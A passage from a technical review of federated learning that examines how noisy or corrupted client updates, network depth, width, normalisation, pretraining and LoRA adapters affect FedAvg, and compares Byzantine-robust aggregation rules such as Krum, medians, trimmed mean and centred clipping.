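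Three other datasets in the 2026 paper make the flat result look unusual. On photographs of skin lesions, six clients trained EfficientNet, which is also a deep convolutional network. FedAvg reached 65.4% with one noisy client, 41.8% with two and 16.3% with three or more. For two other tasks, five clients trained TransUNet, a large network that combines convolutions with a transformer, to outline organs in medical images. On ultrasound images, the Dice score, which measures how well the predicted outline overlaps with the correct one, fell from 82.9% with one noisy client to 52.3% with two and 3.1% with three. On X-rays, it fell from 79.3% with one noisy client to 39.7% with two. The description of the sensitivity test gives values of s only for FEMNIST and Camelyon17, so these results can't show which network tolerates the most noise. They do show that the amount of noise can strongly affect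 accuracy in large networks too.

### Saturation or earlier instability

One explanation for the flat result is saturation, meaning that a single noisy hospital might already do all the damage that noise can do. Saturation appeared in the skin-lesion results, where accuracy was exactly 16.3% with three, four and five noisy clients. This suggests that the model had stopped distinguishing between images.

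On Camelyon17, that pattern appears under stronger corruptions but not under noise. The next table gives FedAvg's accuracy in per cent when the corrupted clients reversed the signs of their parameters, sent random weights, or picked one of the three corruptions at random each round.

| Data | Corruption | 1 client | 2 clients | 3 clients | 4 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Sign reversal | 83.6 | 76.6 | 21.4 | 1.5 |
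| FEMNIST | Random weights | 85.6 | 77.2 | 79.6 | 57.2 |
| FEMNIST | Changing | 84.9 | 81.6 | 43.7 | 29.4 |
| Camelyon17 | Sign reversal | 50.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 50.4 |
| Camelyon17 | Random weights | 50.4 | 50.4 | 50.4 | 50.4 |
| Camelyon17 | Changing | 61.5 | 68.2 | 53.6 | 50.1 |

Sign reversal and random weights reduced accuracy on Camelyon17 to chance level, with standard deviations of only 0.4 points. Under noise, accuracy stayed 8 to 12 points higher, so it could still have fallen further.

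If the large standard deviations under noise describe the spread across hospitals, the model worked far better at some hospitals than at others. For example, four hospitals at 50% and one at 94% would give a mean of 58.8% and a standard deviation of 17.6 points. Averaged batch normalisation statistics that happen to suit one scanner could produce this pattern even without noise.

The other explanation is that training on Camelyon17 was unstable to begin with. FedAvg might end up near 60% even with five honest hospitals, in which case the noise would make little difference. The runs with changing corruptions support this. With two corrupted hospitals, at least one should send reversed or random parameters in eight rounds out of nine. These corruptions are much stronger than noise of 1.5%, but the model still reached 68.2%, more than in any run with noise alone. The outcome must therefore depend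 heavily on chance, or on which corruptions fall in the last rounds, so a difference of a few points between Camelyon17 runs is weak evidence of the noise's effect.

The two explanations can also be combined. If training is already close to failing, a very small disturbance might make it fail, and a larger one would have the same effect. The noise would then still cause the failure, but its size would hardly matter. Such a result would measure how close the set-up was to failing, and a more stable optimiser or a different normalisation layer could change it even if the depth stayed the same.

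### The missing baseline

A run of FedAvg with five honest hospitals would help to decide between these explanations. An accuracy of 90% would mean that the noise caused a loss of about 30 points, while 60% would mean that it had almost no effect. The result tables in both papers start with one corrupted client, so they don't include this baseline. The FEMNIST results lack it too, but accuracy there is lower with seven corrupted clients than with one, which is enough to show that noise does harm.

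Both papers plot validation accuracy for plain FedAvg and for a damped version, in which each round moves the shared model less than the round before. These runs appear to involve only honest clients. Damping steadied training on Camelyon17 and made little difference on FEMNIST. Konstantin and Mukhopadhyay introduced damping after seeing performance decline gradually beyond a certain number of rounds. This supports the view that the Camelyon17 set-up had a problem before anyone added noise, but doesn't show how much of the final loss that problem explains.

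The network itself can learn the task in the time available, since in the same experiments it reached 80.2% with one noisy hospital under a rule that keeps one client's update and discards the rest. But this rule removes both the noise and the averaging of different hospitals, so we can't tell from this result which of the two had caused the trouble.

Other results suggest that FedAvg can do well on these data. *FedDAG* (2025), a study of how well federated models transfer to new hospitals, trained on Camelyon17 with one hospital left out at a time and tested on the missing one. FedAvg averaged 90.8%, 79.5% and 80.9% on three performance measures. Testing on an unfamiliar hospital should be harder than testing on the hospitals that took part in training, as Konstantin and Mukhopadhyay did. The comparison is rough, because the three scores measure different things and *FedDAG* did not set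 out to match their network or training schedule. Still, differences between the hospitals alone are unlikely to explain why FedAvg reached only 60% in their test. If training was unstable from the start, it was probably because of how their network and its training settings interacted with those differences.

### How much of the gap depth could explain

If the noise did cause the instability in both networks, the chain of layers described earlier gives a rough idea of how much of the gap could come from depth. The noise is independent for each parameter, so the typical change in a chain's output grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers. Going from 2 layers to 121 should lower the tolerable noise by a factor of about 8. The observed factor is 50 in the shared model, or 80 in s.

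Noise of 15% in each of two layers changes the chain's output by about 21%. In a chain of 121 layers, noise of about 1.9% per layer produces the same change. One corrupted client in five would cause that much noise at s of just under 10, but DenseNet121 became unstable at s = 1.5, where the chain's output would change by only about 3%. Depth alone would therefore leave a factor of about six unexplained.

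The formula draws a new random number for each parameter, so the noise should not push every layer in the same direction. If it did, the errors would align, and the 121-layer chain would reach a change of about 32% at s of about 1.2. This is the same change as in the two-layer chain with aligned errors of 15% per layer. An s of 1.2 is so close to the observed 1.5 that depth alone would seem to explain the result.

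The corrupted client also adds new noise in every round. Even if honest training repaired none of it, 12 rounds at 0.3% would add up to only about 1%, for which the chain predicts an 11% change. That is still about half of what the small network received in a single round at s = 120.

Unlike the chain, a real DenseNet121 has skip connections, which should make it less sensitive, and batch normalisation, which could make it more sensitive if its statistics are outdated. Among trained networks, ResNet50 tolerated weight noise that ruined ShuffleNet, a network of similar depth. A deep network that can't tolerate such noise may therefore be fragile for reasons other than its depth.

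Sign reversal allows a comparison that doesn't depend on the choice of s. If corrupted clients multiply their parameters by −1 and the other clients roughly agree, one corrupted client in five shrinks the averaged parameters by 40%, and two in eight shrink them by 50%. The small network still reached 76.6% after the 50% shrinkage, while DenseNet121 did no better than guessing after the 40% shrinkage. A deep network with outdated stored averages could fail this way by giving almost the same output for every image, which would score 50% on data with equally many patches of each kind, as DenseNet121 did. But a network that never learned the task would also score 50%, and without a baseline that explanation can't be ruled out either.

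When DenseNet121 was trained across five hospitals with these settings, plain FedAvg performed poorly with even one slightly noisy client, whereas the small network on FEMNIST tolerated far stronger noise. Because the two training set-ups differ in more than the number of layers, the factor of 80 can't be used to estimate the effect of the extra layers.

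## What other comparisons of architectures show

The DenseNet121 test changed the data, the optimiser and the normalisation layer along with the depth. Several other studies compare architectures on the same data, but nearly all involve only honest clients. They measure how much accuracy a network loses when client data differ, which may differ from how much it loses when an update is corrupted.

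### Nineteen networks with honest clients

In the broadest comparison, *Handling Data Heterogeneity via Architectural Design for Federated Visual Recognition*, Pieri, Restom and colleagues (2023) trained 19 image-recognition networks from five families with FedAvg. The families were convolutional networks, transformers, MLP-Mixers, hybrids and metaformers. Transformers cut an image into patches and combine information from all of them through an operation called self-attention. MLP-Mixers combine the patches with fully connected layers instead, and hybrids use both convolution and self-attention. Metaformers keep a transformer's block structure but replace some or all of the self-attention with another operation, in one case multiplication by a random matrix.

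Apart from one Mixer, the networks had 21 to 31 million parameters, and all started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Pieri and colleagues split CIFAR-10 among five clients in three ways, with ten, four or two classes per client. They trained each network for 100 rounds, with one pass over the local data per round, and also trained it centrally for comparison. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ten of the networks, and the last column shows the drop in accuracy from central training to federated training with two classes per client.

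| Network | Family | Central | Four classes | Two classes | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 95.9 | 92.7 | 59.9 | 36.0 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | Convolutional | 97.6 | 95.1 | 80.5 | 17.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 97.2 | 96.6 | 93.5 | 3.7 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 97.6 | 97.6 | 95.7 | 1.9 |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 97.6 | 98.2 | 96.8 | 0.8 |
| gMLP-S | MLP-Mixer | 96.9 | 97.6 | 96.1 | 0.8 |
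| ConvMixer | Hybrid | 97.4 | 94.4 | 74.1 | 23.3 |
| MaxViT-T | Hybrid | 98.0 | 97.3 | 92.0 | 6.0 |
| CAFormer-S18 | Metaformer | 98.1 | 98.3 | 97.1 | 1.0 |
| RandFormer-S36 | Metaformer | 95.7 | 94.6 | 91.3 | 4.4 |

With four classes per client, no network fell below 92.7%. The networks differed widely only with two classes per client, so the choice of network mattered mainly under extreme label skew.

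ConvFormer, a Metaformer that uses convolution instead of self-attention, lost only 1.2 points, and even RandFormer, with its random matrix, lost far less than ResNet-50. These results suggest that self-attention does not explain the success of transformers, contrary to earlier work by Qu and colleagues.

Pieri and colleagues also used three datasets with more natural divisions. CelebA has photographs of 227 celebrities, who each act as a client with about five images, and the network must decide whether the person is smiling. Fed-ISIC2019 has skin-lesion images from six clients with different imaging systems. GLD-23K has photographs of 203 landmarks taken by 233 smartphone users. These were the accuracies in per cent for six of the networks:

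| Network | CelebA | Fed-ISIC2019 | GLD-23K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.9 | 67.6 | 54.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 87.5 | 78.6 | 65.5 |
| ViT-S | 87.3 | 82.3 | 76.6 |
| ConvFormer-S18 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 53.8 |
| CAFormer-S18 | 87.5 | 83.1 | 57.8 |
| ConvMixer | 56.5 | 58.6 | 45.0 |

The ranking of architectures changes with the dataset. CAFormer did best on CIFAR-10 and the skin lesions, but on the landmarks it was 19 points behind ViT-S and only slightly ahead of ResNet-50. The comparison includes centralised results only for CIFAR-10, so we can't tell whether CAFormer's low score on the landmarks comes from differences between photographers or would also appear in centralised training.

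### The part played by normalisation

ResNet-50, EfficientNet and ConvMixer, which lost the most accuracy on CIFAR-10, all use batch normalisation. Pieri and colleagues therefore changed the normalisation layers in three networks and repeated the test with two classes per client. Accuracies are percentages.

| Network | Normalisation | Central | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAtNet-0 | Batch | 97.5 | 20.9 |
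| CoAtNet-0 | Batch and layer | 97.7 | 94.2 |
| PoolFormer-S12 | Batch | 95.3 | 51.5 |
| PoolFormer-S12 | Layer | 95.6 | 91.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Batch | 95.9 | 59.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Layer | 92.8 | 72.2 |

PoolFormer gives the clearest result, a 40-point gain from changing only the normalisation. The paper labels the better CoAtNet as the layer-normalisation version, but its figures match those of the original network, which has batch normalisation in its convolutional blocks and layer normalisation in its attention blocks. If the label is wrong, using batch normalisation in part of a network does not necessarily ruin its performance.

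ResNet-50 still lost 20.6 points of accuracy with layer normalisation. (The paper gives 26.6, which doesn't match its own accuracies.) The new normalisation layers had no pretraining, which probably explains why the model also did worse under central training. The rest of its design may also have contributed to the loss, but this test can't separate that from the lack of pretraining.

The same results include two networks that share a design but differ in depth, PoolFormer-S12 with 12 blocks and PoolFormer-S36 with 36. With layer normalisation, the shallower one lost 4.1 points and the deeper one 1.9. The deeper network also has more parameters and was more accurate to begin with, so depth may not explain the smaller loss. But these results show no sign that extra depth makes a network less tolerant of label skew.

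### Changing the architecture or the optimiser

Pieri and colleagues claim that changing the architecture helps more than changing the optimiser. They tested three networks with FedAvg, FedAvg with server momentum, FedProx and SCAFFOLD. Each client had CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Data | Network | FedAvg | Momentum | FedProx | SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
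| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 59.9 | 80.2 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNeXt-T | 93.5 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CAFormer-S18 | 97.1 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Fed-ISIC2019 | ResNet-50 | 67.6 | 66.2 | 68.0 | 62.2 |
| Fed-ISIC2019 | ConvNeXt-T | 78.6 | 79.0 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| Fed-ISIC2019 | CAFormer-S18 | 83.1 | 83.8 | 83.0 | 77.1 |

The numbers support the claim. Replacing ResNet-50 with CAFormer gained 37 points on CIFAR-10 and 15.5 on the skin lesions, while the best change of optimiser gained 20 and 0.4 points respectively. The paper's text mentions only momentum as an optimiser that helped ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, but all three alternatives raised its accuracy by 18 to 20 points. Changing the optimiser helped the failing network a great deal but made hardly any difference to the other two.

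The gain from FedProx is surprising, since FedProx stayed within about a point of FedAvg in other tests. Pieri and colleagues tuned the optimisers and reported the best results, which may have favoured the methods with more settings to adjust. Replacing the network also replaces its normalisation layers and pretrained weights. Someone choosing a ready-made network gets all of these together, but the gain from replacing the network doesn't show that the arrangement of layers is responsible.

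### A small network and two deeper ones

*Performance and Communication Cost of Deep Neural Networks in Federated Learning Environments* (Alotaibi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question about depth. It compares VGG-11, ResNet-18 and a network with two convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ResNet-18 used group normalisation instead of batch normalisation. Each of the 100 clients had 500 images, and ten clients took part in each of the 300 rounds. In the non-IID runs, each client had only a fifth of the classes.

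On the non-IID CIFAR-10 data, VGG-11 did worse than both the small network and ResNet-18. ResNet-18 is the deepest of the three, so accuracy did not simply fall with depth. VGG-11 lacks skip connections, has the most parameters, and started slowly even on IID data. All three networks used the same learning rate, which may not have suited VGG-11. In 2021, Li, Diao and colleagues had likewise found that ResNet-50 usually matched VGG-9 in final accuracy, though it trained less stably.

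Larger networks also require clients to upload more data. With IID data and five local passes in batches of 16, the small network reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 35 rounds and 2.9 gigabytes of uploads. ResNet-18 needed 45 rounds and 18.7 gigabytes, and VGG-11 needed 75 rounds and 78.7 gigabytes.

### Why a wider network suffers less from differing data

Width has a stronger theoretical basis than depth. Jian and Liu (2025), in *Widening the Network Mitigates the Impact of Data Heterogeneity on FedAvg*, prove that the effect of client heterogeneity shrinks as a network gets wider. Let h be the width of the narrowest layer, and let the learning rate be η₀/h. The argument has three steps:

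1. In a wide network, many parameters influence each output, so the gradient of the output with respect to all parameters has a length of order √h. One training step therefore moves the parameters by about (1/h)·√h = 1/√h, but changes the output by about (1/√h)·√h = 1. A wider network learns the same change in its predictions while its parameters move less.
2. Over such a short distance, the network is almost linear in its parameters. If θ⁰ are the starting parameters and J(x) is the gradient of the output there, then f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ⁰) + J(x)·(θ − θ⁰), with an error of order 1/√h.
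3. If a model is linear in its parameters, averaging the clients' parameters gives the same predictions as averaging the clients' predictions. Averaging then does no damage of its own.

After each round, the average distance between the clients' models and the shared model is at most

2η₀HCR₀ / (√h · (1 − q))

where H is the number of local steps, R₀ bounds the initial error, C limits the gradients, and q is a factor below 1. The bound on the training error has one part that shrinks by the factor q in every round and another that is proportional to this distance. More rounds don't remove the second part, but greater width does.

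Jian and Liu also bound how far the shared model moves from its starting point during training, and that bound shrinks as 1/√h too. Relative to this distance, the clients may therefore disagree just as much in a wide network as in a narrow one. The disagreement does less harm in a wide network because the network is nearly linear over that distance.

Near-linearity alone can't remove client drift. The earlier example with two clients and one parameter corresponds to a linear model with squared-error loss, yet FedAvg settled at 0.604 instead of 0.8. Two further assumptions account for the difference.

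One assumption is that the neural tangent kernel, a matrix describing how a training step on one example changes the output for another, has full rank. The linearised network can then fit all clients' training examples at once, so a single model can make every client's gradient zero, and the clients' optima no longer conflict. This assumption is plausible for large networks that can memorise their training data, but not if clients give the same input different labels.

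The other assumption is needed only for the strongest result, that an infinitely wide network trained with FedAvg ends up with the same parameters as one trained centrally. Jian and Liu assume that η₀ times the number of local steps is small enough for its square to be negligible. But client drift is itself an effect of that order, so the assumption removes some of the drift that width is supposed to remove. In the two-client example with ten local steps, the fixed point returns to 0.8 as the learning rate approaches zero, with no change in width.

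The proofs also assume fully connected networks, a squared-error loss and full-batch gradient descent with very small steps. Unlike many earlier results on FedAvg, they don't require convex losses or a bound on gradient dissimilarity.

### Width in practice

Jian and Liu tested the result under more ordinary conditions, using batches of 64, a fixed learning rate of 0.1 and the usual classification loss. They divided MNIST and CIFAR-10 among ten clients with a Dirichlet α of 0.1. The table shows how much test accuracy fell, in per cent, when they replaced IID data with non-IID data.

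| Network and data | Base width | ×2 | ×4 | ×8 | ×16 | ×32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 17.4 | 9.5 | 6.3 | – | 2.0 | – |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 44.9 | 26.7 | – | 5.1 | – | 2.4 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 44.6 | 29.1 | 18.7 | – | 14.8 | – |

Greater width helped in all three designs, but much less in the ResNet, where going from four to sixteen times the base width reduced the loss only from 18.7% to 14.8%. This ResNet follows the original wide ResNets, which use batch normalisation. If Jian and Liu kept batch normalisation, the mismatch between clients' statistics could explain why a substantial loss remained.

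Local training was also short, at five steps per round. With 50,000 images divided among ten clients, one pass takes about 78 steps on average, so the clients went through about a sixteenth of their data between averaging rounds. Longer local training would give their models more time to drift apart. Extra width also greatly increases communication, because a layer 16 times as wide on both sides has 256 times as many weights to send.

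This protection doesn't extend to corrupted updates. The theorem relies on every client's parameters staying close to the starting point, and a client that reverses the signs of all its parameters ends up far from it. As calculated earlier, noise proportional to the weights causes about the same error in a layer's output at any width.

### Depth with corrupted clients

One comparison on corrupted updates points in the opposite direction to the DenseNet121 result. In experiments with 25 clients, five of them malicious, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (*Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*, 2024) found that a network with two convolutional layers and no batch normalisation was less robust than ResNet-20, which is deeper and has batch normalisation. They used ResNet-20 for their main experiments partly because attackers could easily stop smaller networks from converging, which made attacks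 hard to compare.

The datasets differed here too. The small network classified Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, while ResNet-20 classified CIFAR-10. Fashion-MNIST is generally easier, so we would expect the data to favour the small network, but it did worse. However, the experiment did not hold the relative perturbation fixed, and the server used robust aggregation rules instead of a plain average, so the outcome also depends on how well those rules worked with each network. The result can't establish that deep networks are safer, but it is a good counterexample to the claim that shallow networks always are.

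*XFED* (2026) reports that attacks were effective on Fashion-MNIST against both a three-layer network and AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network, and concludes that a deeper network does not protect a federated system. This does not show that the two networks are equally sensitive, because an attack can succeed against both and still do more damage to one. The networks also differ in more than depth, and the server again used robust aggregation rules.

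No published federated experiment appears to vary only depth while keeping the data, the training and the relative size of the errors sent by corrupted clients the same. None appears to do this for width either. A pair such as PoolFormer-S12 and PoolFormer-S36 would suit a test of depth, because they differ mainly in the number of blocks and are available with layer normalisation.

### Pretrained starting weights

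A pretrained network already has useful features, so clients may need to change its parameters less than if they started from random ones. If the parameters stay close to their starting values, averaging should do less harm, for much the same reason as in a wide network. Pieri and colleagues cite earlier studies in which pretraining greatly reduced the effect of non-IID data.

Their own results show that pretraining is not enough if the network has batch normalisation. With five clients holding two classes each, the pretrained ResNet-50 was 37 points less accurate than with IID data. ResNet-20 lost about 46 points in Wang, Shi and Chang's test, which divided CIFAR-10 in a similar way. The networks and training settings differed, so we can't attribute the smaller loss to pretraining. Zhao and colleagues had also found that FedAvg on skewed data could make a centrally trained network worse.

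Pretraining may also affect which architecture performs best. Transformers usually need a lot of training data, so they might do less well against convolutional networks if all were trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights. The main results of Pieri and colleagues don't include such runs, so their ranking applies to pretrained networks.

Pretraining also makes the normalisation layer harder to replace, because the other weights have adapted to the old one. When ResNet-50 received new normalisation layers without pretraining, its accuracy fell by 3 points under central training but rose by 12 with two classes per client. The replacement is therefore worthwhile when clients have very different classes, but may reduce accuracy when they have similar ones.

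### Training only some of the layers

Clients can also leave part of the network unchanged. This can be effective when label skew mostly damages one part, such as the classifier in the earlier experiment on preserved features.

*FedPLT* (Dabaja and El-Azouzi, 2026) uses partial training to include devices too weak to train a whole network. It divides each layer into parts of equal size and assigns each client as many parts as it can handle. Each client computes its loss using the complete network but updates only its assigned parts. The paper reports about the same accuracy as full FedAvg with 71% to 82% fewer trained parameters per client.

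Accuracy depends on which parts of a model each client trains, as well as how many. On CIFAR-10 with a fully connected network, FedPLT was 7.5% more accurate than a method that has weak clients train only the later layers, and 20% more accurate than one that removes units at random. These experiments involved honest clients with limited hardware, so they don't show whether partial training makes a model more or less sensitive to corruption.

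Training only part of the network on each client could weaken dilution, the shrinking of a corrupted client's error when the server averages it with other clients' updates. Suppose that 20 clients each train a quarter of the parameters, and the server averages each part over the five clients that trained it. A corrupted client's error is then divided by five instead of 20, though it reaches only a quarter of the network. If the client adds noise with a fixed standard deviation to each parameter it trains, the total length of the error in the shared model is twice what it would be if every client trained all the parameters.

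### Adapters for large models

Large language models and vision transformers are often too big for clients to train or send in full. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + BA

B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension r is called the rank. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, clients train 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

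This creates a new problem for FedAvg, even when all clients are honest. As *RBLA+* (2026) explains, averaging B and A separately does not generally give the average of the products BA. For two clients with equal weight, the error is

½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂) − ½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)

so it grows as the clients' factors move apart. In an extreme case with single numbers, one client has B = A = 1 and the other has B = A = −1. Both have the same correction, 1, but the averaged factors are zero and the correction disappears. In practice the clients start each round from the same factors, which keeps the error smaller.

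Freezing A and training only B removes the error, because all clients then multiply by the same A. But A then can't adapt to the task. *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA* (2025) instead trains the two factors in turn, so that one is always the same for every client. It proves that, for linear regression with rank-1 adapters, alternating reaches the best solution exponentially fast, while a fixed A limits the result. "Robust" in the title refers to coping with fewer trained parameters and more clients, not to corrupted updates.

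High-rank adapters can also become unstable as the number of clients grows. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilized Fine-Tuning with LoRA in Federated Learning*, trace this to the variance that arises when the server combines many updates. They multiply BA by c√(N/r), where N is the number of clients and c is a constant, and report faster and more stable training at high rank. But this factor would also enlarge errors. Averaging divides a fixed error in one client's B by N, and multiplying by √N would leave it divided by only √N. With 100 clients, the error would be divided by 10 instead of 100.

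Adapters limit some kinds of damage because a corrupted client cannot change W₀. Suppose ten clients compute the same factors, but one of them reverses the signs of both before sending them. Each averaged factor shrinks to 0.8 of its correct value, and their product to 0.64. If BA is 2% as large as W₀, the whole matrix changes by only about 0.7%, compared with 20% if clients send the full matrix and one reverses its sign. The model loses part of what it learned in federated training and moves back towards the pretrained network. A plain average does not limit the size of errors, however, so a client that sends enormous factors could still ruin the model.

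For this reason, comparing a small network trained in full with a large one trained through adapters can't isolate the effect of architecture. *TinyGuard* (2026) tests a defence with both kinds of training, using 50 clients, non-IID data and 10% to 40% of the clients corrupted. One network is a small vision transformer trained from scratch. The other is ViT-Small, which has 22 million parameters, but its clients train and send only 220,000 parameters as rank-8 adapters. If ViT-Small kept more of its accuracy under the same attack, the frozen weights could be the reason.

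## Aggregation rules that compare parameters, and how client differences weaken them

Unlike a plain average, a robust aggregation rule limits the influence of updates that lie far from the others. The best-known rules use only the updates that clients send, so the server needs no test data. They work well when honest updates lie close together, but clients with differing data send updates that lie far apart even when they are honest.

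### Five rules

Let u₁, …, uₙ be the updates of n clients, each a list of d numbers, and let f be the number of corrupted clients the server prepares for. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) defines four of the rules below, and *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) defines the trimmed mean.

In Krum, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest updates, then keeps only the update with the smallest sum. Krum relies on honest updates being close to one another, so that a corrupted update far from them has few close neighbours and a larger sum.

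The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. Only which side of the middle a corrupted value falls on matters, so a value of a million does no more harm than one slightly above all the honest values.

The trimmed mean also handles each parameter separately. The server sorts the n values, drops the f highest and the f lowest, and averages the remaining n − 2f.

The geometric median is the vector v with the smallest total distance to all updates, Σ‖v − uₖ‖. Minimising the sum of squared distances would instead give the mean. Every update has the same influence on v, however far away it is. There is no formula for v, so the server approximates it in several passes.

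Centred clipping starts from a guess v of the average, such as the previous round's result, and computes

v + (1/n) Σₖ (uₖ − v) · min(1, τ/‖uₖ − v‖)

This shortens every deviation longer than τ to length τ, so a single client can move the result by at most τ/n.

Suppose that four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 for a model with one parameter, and a corrupted client sends 100.

| Rule | Result |
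|---|---|
| Mean of the four honest updates | 1.10 |
| Mean of all five updates | 20.88 |
| Krum, f = 1 | 1.00 |
| Median, coordinate-wise or geometric | 1.10 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 1 | 1.20 |
| Centred clipping, v = 1 and τ = 1 | 1.28 |

The geometric and coordinate-wise medians coincide only because there is a single parameter. If three clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the geometric median equals the mean, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), because two of the three clients sent zero for every parameter, so everything the clients learned is lost. Clients that hold one class each come close to this case. For every class, one client raises the score and all the others lower it, so the median lowers it too.

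### What the rules assume

All five rules need a majority of honest clients. Krum and the trimmed mean also need a value for f, and centred clipping needs a suitable τ, which depends on how far apart the honest updates lie. The proof for centred clipping covers at most 10% corrupted clients. As defined here, the rules count every client equally, whereas FedAvg gives more weight to clients with more data. Weighting clients by the size of their data would be risky, because a corrupted client could claim to have any amount.

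Allouah and colleagues measure robustness with a coefficient κ. A rule R has this coefficient if, for every set S of n − f updates with average ū,

‖R(u₁, …, uₙ) − ū‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖uₖ − ū‖² over S)

The condition covers every such set because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. If the honest updates are identical, the right-hand side is zero and the rule recovers them exactly. If they differ, the permitted error grows with their variance. The condition places no restrictions on the corrupted updates.

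They prove these values of κ for four of the rules (for Krum, in a slightly modified version):

| Rule | κ | 1 corrupted in 10 | 1 corrupted in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 6.75 | 6.06 |
| Either median | 4(1 + r)² | 5.06 | 4.08 |
| Lowest possible for any rule | r | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Here r = f/(n − 2f). The values for the rules are upper bounds, so they don't show which rule does best in practice. But only the trimmed mean's coefficient approaches zero as corrupted clients become rare, and this reflects a real difference between the rules. Suppose half the honest clients send −1 and half send 1, so their mean is 0. If a single corrupted client also sends 1, most clients are now sending 1, and Krum and both medians return 1 however many honest clients there are.

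### Outvoted without an attacker

Client differences can cause these rules to give wrong results even if every client is honest. If five clients send 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, the mean is 0.4, but both medians and Krum return 0. If the 1 stands for a disease that only two of five hospitals treat, the shared model never learns to recognise it, because the same two hospitals are outnumbered in every round.

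Like the median, any rule with a finite κ that is designed to tolerate two corrupted clients among these five must return 0. The three clients that sent 0 might be the only honest ones, and since they agree exactly, the definition allows no error. The rule must also return 0 when all five clients are honest, because the server receives the same numbers. A rule designed to tolerate only one corrupted client can return other values. The trimmed mean, for example, returns 0.33 with f = 1 and 0 with f = 2. Overestimating the number of corrupted clients can therefore make the result less accurate when all clients are honest.

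Karimireddy and colleagues demonstrated the effect on MNIST. They made each digit about half as common as the one before, sorted the images by digit and divided them among the clients. No clients were corrupted, and they sent a gradient after every step, so client drift did not affect the results. The last column of the table comes from a separate test with equally common digits, fewer training steps and five corrupted clients among 25. Accuracies are in per cent.

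| Rule | Sorted data, no corrupted clients | Sorted data, mimic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 37.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 91.5 |

With IID data and no corrupted clients, all five rules reached about 98% or 99% accuracy. The figures for sorted data understate the damage, because the test images were as uneven as the training images. The two most common digits made up about 75% of the test images, and the three most common about 88%. A model with 80% accuracy had therefore learned only two or three digits, and would score between 20% and 30% if all ten were equally common. Larger batches don't solve the problem, because the gradients differ due to the data, not sampling noise.

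In the mimic attack, every corrupted client copies the update of the same honest client. Each copy is a valid update, so no test of single updates can reject it, but the copied update now counts more than once. If the honest updates are 0, 0, 1 and 1, their mean is 0.5. A corrupted client that copies one of the zeros moves the plain average only to 0.4, but the median to 0. This explains why Krum and the medians did worse than no protection.

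Centred clipping did almost as well as the mean in both tests, perhaps because it hardly differed from the mean. If τ exceeds the length of nearly all deviations, the rule clips almost nothing and returns nearly the mean. That is harmless against mimics, but a large τ also lets an attacker's update move the result further.

### An error that no rule can remove

Could a cleverer rule recognise which clients are merely unusual? Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, it could not. Let δ be the fraction of corrupted clients, gₖ the gradient of honest client k, and g the average gradient of the honest clients. They assume that, at all parameters,

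average over honest k of ‖gₖ − g‖² ≤ ζ²

This is a bound on gradient dissimilarity, like the one in the convergence theory of FedAvg. For any training method, there are then smooth, strongly convex losses on which the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least order

δζ²/μ

where μ is the smallest curvature of the losses. The squared gradient at the final model is at least of order δζ². Neither quantity shrinks with more rounds, larger batches or more computation.

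The proof compares two situations that look identical to the server. Suppose four of five hospitals have the loss x²/2, with an optimum at 0, and the fifth has x²/2 − x, with an optimum at 1.

- If all five are honest, the best shared model is x = 0.2.
- If the fifth is corrupted and only pretends to have that loss, the best model for the four honest hospitals is x = 0.

The server receives the same information in both cases and must give the same answer. The safest choice is 0.1, which is wrong by 0.1 either way. If the fifth hospital's optimum were at 10, the unavoidable error would be 1. In general, this construction gives an excess loss of δζ²/(8μ). (The paper's proof has 4 in place of 8, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

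The theorem assumes the training method has access to every client's complete loss function, so a better way to compare updates doesn't help. Only outside information could help, such as trusted data on the server or knowledge of which hospitals are reliable. But the bound describes the worst case, in which the corrupted client imitates a plausible honest one. Random weights or a sign reversal may look unlike anything an honest client would send, and a rule can then reject them and avoid the worst-case error.

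Karimireddy and colleagues also describe a condition under which the error disappears. Suppose that the honest clients' gradients satisfy

average over honest k of ‖gₖ − g‖² ≤ B²‖g‖²

At the shared optimum g is zero, so every honest client's gradient must be zero too. A single model then suits all of them, which can happen when a network has enough parameters to fit all the training data. As training approaches that point, honest updates become more alike and corrupted ones are easier to distinguish. With a suitable aggregation rule, training then converges to a point where the gradient is zero.

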